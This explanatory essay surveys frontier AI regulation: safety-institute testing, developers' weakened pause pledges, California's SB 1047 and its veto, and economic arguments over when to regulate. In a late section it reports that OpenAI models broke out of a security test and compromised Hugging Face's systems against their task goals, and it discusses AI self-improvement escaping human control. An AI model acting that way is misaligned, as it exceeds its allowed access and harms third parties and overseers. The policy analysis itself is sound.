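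The institute can test a model without guardrails to learn roughly what someone who stole the weights could do with it. Testing the guardrails separately shows how much protection they add against misuse by everyone else. A tester who has only the finished product cannot easily tell whether a harmless answer means that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that it is refusing to use it.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. An institute that relies on the company's cooperation cannot require testing to finish earlier.

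An institute does not need the developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights are public. In 2025, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models, which it could download, and published the results. When an institute tests a closed model, it has to weigh informing the public against the risk of revealing an unfixed flaw to attackers. It also has to keep the developer willing to return for the next test.

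Funding limits what each institute can do with its access. CAISI has the smaller budget and staff, although it has to cover the country where most frontier developers are based. Some bills now in Congress would give CAISI a formal role, but in 2026 it still worked largely by agreement with developers.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested AI products without telling the companies. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence* in November 2026 that its investigators got past the safeguards of four widely used AI services (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and obtained information that could help someone carry out an attack.

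The test had limits. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and could not compare the four services, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the result does not show how much the chatbots contributed. But a covert test has the advantage that the company cannot prepare for it, as it could for an arranged one, and a few successful attempts were enough to show that the safeguards could fail.

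GAO could not order anyone to fix the problems it found. The companies replied in writing, describing their work on safeguards, and OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused many of the requests. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the investigation, said her committee would hold a hearing on AI risks to homeland security early in the new Congress. UK AISI and CAISI have much the same limits as GAO. When they find a problem, they can tell the developer, warn other officials or publish.

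### The retreat from promises to pause

No testing body could impose a delay, so developers' own promises to stop mattered more. Anthropic made one of the clearest such promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in September 2023. It pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge.

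The Future of Life Institute reports that the new version replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following on its own. Anthropic would now only consider pausing, and its decision would depend partly on competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

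Anthropic's stated reason was that stopping alone could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research.

This argument has some force. A pause does little good if another company releases an equally capable model three months later, and a company that falls behind may have less influence over how others behave. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. The pledge was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold under commercial pressure, and in a close race a company can nearly always point to a rival about to catch up. One of the institute's reviewers judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

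The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and its leadership can override the internal group that advises on safety. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. When several companies make their safeguards conditional on one another's, one careless company can give all the others a reason to relax theirs.

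In the Seoul commitments, the promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for competition. The companies could argue that they have kept to the commitments, which allowed them to change their approach if they gave public reasons. But if they can change that promise whenever the market changes, it offers little protection in the situation for which the signatories wrote it.

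Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. That is a fair conclusion about the pledges to pause, but the frameworks improved in other ways. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and models used internally. Meta's describes possible dangers in more detail. Anthropic committed to third-party checks on whether it follows its own procedures, and in September 2026 it also promised to admit embedded evaluators.

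The institute noted that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, so the laws may be part of the reason. The laws could also encourage weaker promises, because the safest way for a company to avoid California's penalties is to write a framework that is hard to violate.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three set a similar condition, that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on terms each could verify. None offered to stop first, and their proposals did not say what would trigger a pause, who would decide that the trigger had been reached, or what would allow development to resume.

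## 2024: California's SB 1047 and its veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made the companies' voluntary safety frameworks a legal requirement. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that February. Three campaign groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

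### What the final bill required

The final text of the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model took over the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency could revise the computing thresholds every year, but it could not lower the dollar amounts.

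By 2025, a model just over the bill's computing threshold would have cost too little to meet the cost test, so the bill would not have covered it, based on the estimate in *SB 53 FAQs*.

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a crime committed by a model with little human oversight. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm did not count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

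Before it began training, a developer had to:

- protect the model from theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control
- write a safety and security protocol, follow it, and publish it with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

The protocol resembled a safety framework, but it had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. It also had to describe the company's tests and the conditions for shutting the model down.

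Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The same rule would have applied to using the model inside the company for anything beyond training and testing. Most proposals of the time did not cover such internal use.

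SB 1047 would have required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year from 2026, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. These incidents included the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been harmed.

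SB 1047 would have protected employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, even if the dangerous model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law. The protection would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks. Cloud providers would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut that customer off.

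A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's thresholds, its binding rules for auditors and its guidance to developers. The governor would appoint five members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community, and the legislature's leaders would appoint four. Nobody with a financial interest in a regulated company could serve. The board would have no power to approve or block a model.

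The attorney general would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction over any violation, even before harm occurred. Fines for unsafe conduct applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would consider the quality of its protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

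### What changed between February and August

The early bill gave the state much more power. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the March text, which required a developer to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability. The developer had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. If it could not rule out such a capability, it had to adopt safeguards, and it could not start training while an unreasonable risk remained. The Senate passed a version of the bill in May, 32 to 1.

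In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote parts of the bill. Its *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) sets out the revised version, which by then included the $100 million cost test.

| | March | June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million |
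| Standard of safety | Reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | Existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Outside audit | Audits "as appropriate" | Accredited auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
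| Deletion of a dangerous model | Attorney general could seek it | Attorney general could seek it | No specific power |

Anthropic made the largest set of public requests for amendments. In a letter of July 23, Anthropic (2024) said that it did not support the bill as written but would support it if the legislature adopted all its changes. Its main objection was that the state could sue a company over an inadequate safety protocol before anything had gone wrong, when nobody yet knew what an adequate one looked like. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the law to require companies to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, and to hold them liable if a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe.

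Wiener accepted part of this in amendments on August 15. The final bill abolished the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant in court. It also dropped a requirement that developers and cloud providers publish uniform prices. But it kept the identity checks on cloud customers, the protection for contractors and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for 15 days to report an incident. The final bill did not allow this, but SB 53 later did.

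The concessions won only qualified support. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener the same day opposing the bill. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* criticised the changes for watering down the bill at the industry's request. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

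The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amended text the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Reports on the day gave slightly different numbers, probably because California legislators can add or change votes after a roll call. For example, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, put the Assembly vote at 49 to 15.

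### The arguments over the bill

The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Google, Meta and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to it, and the Chamber called its requirements premature. Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom to veto it. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called the bill ill-informed, according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*.

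Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the most detailed case against the bill. In a letter of August 7, she said there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also thought the tests were too immature to show whether a developer's model could cause a critical harm.

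Wiener replied that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and regretting it later. Anthropic accepted that most existing systems could not yet cause such harm, but thought serious misuse was possible within one to three years. The bill fit that forecast, since the Assembly committee estimated its threshold at about ten times the computing used for the most advanced models of the day. SB 1047 also did not have to deal with discrimination or deepfakes, because the legislature was considering roughly 50 AI bills that year. Lofgren's point about testing was harder to answer because, although a company could take reasonable care with imperfect tests, neither it nor the attorney general could be sure what a court would consider reasonable.

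She overstated the problem, though, when she wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist. The March text had required some developers to implement official guidance, but by late July, as Anthropic's letter shows, they only had to consider it.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) preferred federal controls on the physical materials an attacker would need to make biological or other weapons. These controls would help whether or not the attacker used AI, but they would not address cyberattacks or a model acting on its own.

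The clearest misdescription of the bill came in the dispute over open models. Lofgren wrote that developers would have to build in kill switches, and that no entrepreneur would rely on a model its developer could turn off at any time. The final bill required a shutdown capability only for models and copies that the developer controlled, so a start-up could have run downloaded weights on its own computers without that risk. The June text was less clearly worded but had the same limit. Start-ups that used a model through the developer's servers already faced the risk of a shutdown.

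Her broader concern had more substance. Anyone publishing a covered model's weights would first have had to consider what people might do after removing its safeguards, and a cautious company might well have kept a borderline model closed. Lofgren cited a federal report from July 2024 that advised against restricting open weights for the time being. The August amendments helped people who adapt open models by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning, as Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* explains. They did less for companies such as Meta, which trained large models and gave them away.

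Lofgren also objected that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused its model, but the developer would have been liable only if it had broken one of the bill's duties, such as taking reasonable care. Anthropic defended some shared responsibility, arguing that a laptop maker cannot stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help.

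It is less clear how far a developer can control what happens to a model later. The Assembly committee cited a leaked estimate that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour could begin to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore alter a model substantially while staying far below the threshold at which the bill would treat them as its new developer. The final wording made this more confusing, because it apparently excluded cheaply fine-tuned copies from its definition of a derivative model but still required the original developer to test for the dangers of later modification.

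Some opponents called the bill a licensing scheme. According to CalMatters' transcript, Wiener told a committee that developers would not need the government's permission to release a model. This was true of every version, but the June text came closer to a licence than he acknowledged, because from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release. The final bill required an annual audit but no certificate.

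Fears that the bill would hurt small companies were also hard to square with its text, since few start-ups spend $100 million training one model. Lofgren and Eshoo worried that the few regulated firms would influence the regulator and entrench themselves. The ban on board members with financial interests in those firms would have reduced that risk, though companies could still have lobbied over the agency's rules.

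Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, ThePrint reported, and OpenAI warned that engineers would leave the state. Lofgren pointed out that Meta had recently withheld a new model from Europe because of the rules there. But the bill defined a developer by the model it trained and did not mention the company's location. A company that moved to Texas would probably still have had to comply to sell to Californians, and it would have lost the advantage of being near other AI companies.

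OpenAI mainly argued that national security belongs to the federal government, which has classified information and specialist agencies that California lacks. Lofgren and Eshoo added that open models released in another state would reach California over the internet anyway. Wiener responded that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was not quite fair, since OpenAI had objected to state officials enforcing the safety protocols, though it had not explained what was wrong with the protocols themselves.

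A federal law would have been better in several respects, but California had to decide what to do until Congress passed one, and Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time. SB 1047 would have given way to federal law wherever the two conflicted, so it need not have obstructed Congress. Later events supported Anthropic's doubts. OpenAI's letter had cited Executive Order 14110 as evidence of federal progress, and President Trump revoked the order five months later.

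### What Newsom's veto asked for

Newsom (2024) did not adopt most of these objections in his veto message. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. He did not criticise the audits, the shutdown duty or the whistleblower rules.

Newsom's main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This was an argument for a broader bill. The gap was real, because the agency could lower the computing threshold but could never extend the law to a dangerous model that cost less than $100 million. Executive Order 14110 had partly addressed this problem with a lower threshold for biological models. But the veto left the large models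 unregulated too, and Newsom offered no evidence that the law would have given people a false sense of security.

He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. His objection was a reason to narrow the bill, at least for harmless uses. It was also somewhat misleading, since a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no new duties. The duties fell on the model's developer and concerned critical harm, which the same model might cause when used by someone else.

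Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, as TechRepublic reported in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*. The two criticisms are compatible if Newsom wanted a law that regulated systems of any size according to their uses and dangers. Such a law would have reached many more companies than SB 1047, including some of the smaller ones the bill's opponents said they were defending. Newsom did not propose such a law, but asked for rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI capabilities, without saying what evidence would be enough.

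Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, but the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required. Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted AI experts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The group, which included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, was to help California develop "workable guardrails". It published its report in 2025, a few months before Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53.

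## The argument over regulating before AGI

Newsom's wish for more evidence about AI raises an old problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University observed that a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

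Frontier AI fits the description well. Congress could have set up a licensing agency in 2023, when far fewer people depended on these models, but nobody could say what a safe model was. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, calls much the same problem the "evidence dilemma". AI improves faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

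Many people see the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, as the deadline for regulation. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of licensing, disagree. Their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone" argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, governments have no specific deadline to meet.

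### Reasons to act early

Some steps, such as publishing a model's weights, are permanent, and even everyday uses of AI can be hard to reverse. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman suggest in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) that schools may be unable to give up chatbots even after finding that they harm students' learning.

Legislatures are also slow. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock cite the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to move faster than law. Earlier technologies took decades to go from a breakthrough to widespread use, but Winter and Bullock measure advances in AI in months. They want governments to start building the capacity to regulate now, whether or not those governments expect AI to transform the world. This is a modest request, because a government can hire experts and arrange access to information before deciding what to forbid.

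Companies may become harder to regulate as they grow. A richer company can afford more lobbyists and lawyers, and a government that relies on its products has a reason to avoid disrupting them. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in their 2023 book *Power and Progress* that many technologies have concentrated power, and they expect AI to do the same.

The most urgent argument is that AI may soon speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that many people who work on AI safety expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and the resulting feedback loop to produce superintelligence soon afterwards. Williams notes that such claims are about both where AI is heading and how fast. The speed matters most to legislators, because if the fastest forecasts are right, Congress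 might have only months between the first convincing evidence and a loss of control.

Some people in the industry share this worry. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat from Arizona, responded to Wang by calling for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

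### Reasons to wait

Bad rules can last too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Officials also proposed guaranteeing the government access to private communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. A government can reverse a mistake, as it did here, but people may be harmed in the meantime.

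A law can also fix categories that the technology soon outgrows, as California's outdated 10^26 threshold shows. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives another example, a law that treats all of hiring or insurance as high-risk. Such a law would put software that reads scanned forms in the same category as software that decides who gets a job.

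Even good rules delay AI's benefits if they slow its adoption. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points to studies in which AI made workers more productive, especially those with less skill or experience, and contrasts this evidence with the uncertainty about many of the harms. Waiting to regulate could also allow time for better tests to be developed. Lofgren objected to SB 1047 partly because the existing tests were immature.

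Narayanan and Kapoor also object on principle. They think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count forecasts of AI catastrophe among them. The principle has limits, since governments regulate other dangers on which experts disagree. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their case does not apply to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

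### Two economic models of when to adopt

The economists Acemoglu and Lensman have modeled the question of timing. In their model, a planner decides when each sector of the economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. The damage would grow with the technology's capability, and some sectors that had switched would be unable to switch back.

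The planner does not know whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a random time, so every quiet year makes the planner slightly more optimistic. If μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, μ falls at a rate of λμ(1 − μ). Where damages are large, the planner switches a sector once:

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

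N and O are the capabilities of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. Each unit of the new technology's capability produces α of output and does δ of damage. ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The left side is the sector's immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, which is the old technology's lost output plus the amount by which the new technology's damage exceeds its output.

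Over time μ falls and the new technology's lead grows, so every sector eventually adopts it unless a disaster comes first. The least dangerous sectors adopt it earliest. Adoption starts slowly and usually speeds up once the planner is fairly confident that the technology is safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example assumes a 20% chance of disaster. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched cannot go back. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

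When potential damages are large, the planner adopts a technology more slowly if it promises faster growth. This is because the potential damage also grows faster, and because more of the benefit lies far in the future, so the planner loses relatively little by waiting a few years. If damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need detailed information about the harm in each one. A simpler policy is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allow it in the others.

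The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight. The paper sets the chance of disaster at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. By its equation, a year without a disaster would lower that chance only to about 19%, and 20 such years to about 8%, which helps explain the long wait. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, set at 4% in the example, so it leaves out the explosive growth that some people expect from AGI.

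Gans reaches a different answer by changing how the planner learns. His model has two periods, and evidence of harm comes only from using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so it rises from zero under a complete ban to 100% under full adoption.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and does damage of 3 if it is harmful, and that the planner values the second period at 90% of the first. A planner who sees a 40% chance of harm expects to lose 0.2 in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). The 60% chance that AI proves safe and use continues adds 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6 × 1). The total expected gain is 0.34, so the planner should adopt AI despite the expected loss in the first period.

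More generally, if adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt whenever the chance of harm is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb), where b is the benefit, d the damage and β the weight on the second period. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in his proof imply a plus.) With the numbers above, the limit is about 49%, compared with 33% if the planner learned nothing from adoption.

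If adoption is permanent, the same planner should stay out at a 40% chance of harm. At 35%, Gans's payoffs imply adopting AI in a little under half of the economy, as an experiment. At 25% they imply about 78%, although a planner who could not learn anything would adopt it everywhere. Gans compares the effect of learning on first-period adoption in each case:

| How evidence arrives | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is permanent |
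|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| From tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The main disagreement is about where evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, so the planner can learn while delaying adoption. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn to use the technology safely, but leave that question for later work. Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" and thinks it suits drugs and building materials better than technologies whose effects depend on how people respond, such as a social media algorithm.

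Some risks of frontier AI can be tested before release, such as whether a model knows how to make a pathogen. Others, such as the effects of ten years of chatbot use on schools, can only be learned through use. For the catastrophic risks in American frontier bills, Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that society can learn about risks without widespread adoption is usually closer to the truth, and a pandemic would do too much harm to justify waiting for one to learn about the risk.

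Even lab learning depends on somebody sharing the results. When OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's CSET called for far more details "so we can learn from it", as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*. Mandatory incident reports and outside testing would bring evidence sooner without slowing adoption much, so they make sense under either model. Gans himself recommends improving lab learning and building the capacity to respond to harm.

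### A worked illustration

Legislators usually decide whether to impose a particular rule now or later, and rarely choose a rate of adoption for the whole economy. The example below uses invented numbers to show what the decision about timing depends on.

Suppose that acting now costs C. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real, which has a probability of p, and will pay C later only if it is. But if the danger is real, there is also a chance q that harm comes before the government acts, causing a loss of L. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of pC + pqL, and the government should act now if:

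C(1 − p) < pqL

The left side is the expected saving from not paying for an unnecessary rule. The right side is the expected harm from being late. With p at 5% and L at 1,000, the results are:

| Cost of the rule (C) | Chance that harm comes first (q) | Expected saving from waiting | Expected harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4.75 | 10 | Act now |
| 5 | 5% | 4.75 | 2.5 | Wait |
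| 0.5 | 5% | 0.475 | 2.5 | Act now |

Rules that place little burden on developers, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting, can be worth having even when early harm is unlikely. This helps explain why people who disagree about AGI can agree on these rules and still disagree about licences.

The calculation leaves out rules that fail. If the rule in the top row prevented only 40% of the harm, the benefit of acting early would fall from 10 to 4, and waiting would be better. It also leaves out rules that legislators cannot repeal. If an unnecessary rule cost another 6 after everyone knew it was unnecessary, the expected saving from waiting would rise to 10.45, just enough to favour waiting. But waiting looks worse if companies would by then be powerful enough to block the law.

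Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI risk. They argue that nobody has a set of similar past events, or a precise enough theory, from which to estimate p, and that forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. That is a serious problem here, because lowering p from 5% to 0.5% would make waiting the better choice in every row of the table. But legislators have to choose between regulating now and waiting even if they refuse to estimate p. The calculation is most useful for showing how low a rule's cost would have to be for the rule to remain worthwhile despite a large error in p.

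### Resilience instead of control

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a way to act without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They see AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that will change society as organisations slowly learn to use it. They think governments should mainly invest in resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through measures such as licensing and bans on open models.

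Their main argument about misuse is that a request to a model often doesn't reveal its purpose. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or from someone trying to steal passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the thief whether or not the email was written with AI. For biological weapons, they favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

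Resilience can include regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, because these would help whichever view of AI is right. They also want governments to collect evidence about how people actually misuse AI. Resilience is a good partial answer to the evidence dilemma, since a hospital with better computer security benefits even if the feared AI attack never comes.

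The dilemma returns when defences take longer to build than AI takes to improve. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated in May 2026 that publicly available models were at most a few months behind the frontier. They concluded that restricting models could give defenders only that much time, so governments should put resilience first. But a few months could help a power company that needs to fix its software. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare if governments did it well. Temporary limits on a model and investment in defences can therefore complement each other.

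A few months would not be enough to modernise every hospital's computers or build new vaccine factories. Resilience also needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this and had taken no concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as auditing. Their preferred policy may therefore be harder to carry out than the one they oppose, because a president can restrict one company's model with a single order.

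### What the events of 2026 changed

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk they discussed, meaning that the true risk might be zero. They argued that an AI system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a system that took commands too literally would fail early and harmlessly. The Hugging Face incident weakened the claim that early failures would be harmless. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes models that broke out of a security test and compromised another company's systems, in ways that conflicted with the goals of their tasks.

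It was also far from a catastrophe, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. This supports the case for resilience, because safeguards meant to stop attackers also kept a defender from using the best tools.

New evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development also appeared in 2026, though people disagree about what it shows. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*, the testing organisation METR studied a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. METR relied partly on non-public data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where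 models went from weak to outstanding within a few years.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, replies that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that each further advance should bring a smaller increase in speed. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that each unit of progress has become more expensive. Both sides could be right about the evidence so far, because a developer can get faster for a while without entering a runaway loop.

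Narayanan, a prominent opponent of licensing, agrees with the sceptics that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole research process, because people still do the work that nobody can specify as a task. But he thinks human control could break down once the loop is fully closed and AI improves itself without people. He calls this a much more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. This narrows his disagreement with the people who want early rules, since they can at least agree on a development that regulators should watch for.

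AI still appeared to be spreading slowly through the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, Thompson agreed with them about jobs, pointing to average economic growth and unemployment below 5%, but thought the risks were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary regulation. In *Arvind Narayanan*, a Persuasion interview, Narayanan still expected AI to transform society over decades.

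Slow adoption is a good reason not to rush laws about mass unemployment. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that it is a poor reason to delay rules on misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a bank or hospital to reorganise its work. Frontier companies can also use new models in their own research long before most businesses do.

### Competition with China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that delaying American developers would help China. Altman made this case to senators in 2025. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the website LessWrong, agrees with some of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that the West must keep control of the technology's direction, and must not slow its own defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

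The strength of the China argument depends on how long a rule would delay a developer and how far ahead American companies are. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from November 2026, puts the best Chinese models only a few months behind. A licensing process that took a year could therefore erase the American lead, while a requirement to publish a safety plan or report a stolen model would not. The argument is strong against a long pause by one country alone but weak against most of the disclosure rules legislators have proposed.

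People also disagree about how much a lead of a few months would matter. The Mint columnist doubts that the first company to build a self-improving model would stay ahead for long, because competitors could follow within a month or two and hire its staff. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might consider even a month decisive. This is why belief in rapid self-improvement leads some people to demand a pause and others to insist that the United States must win.

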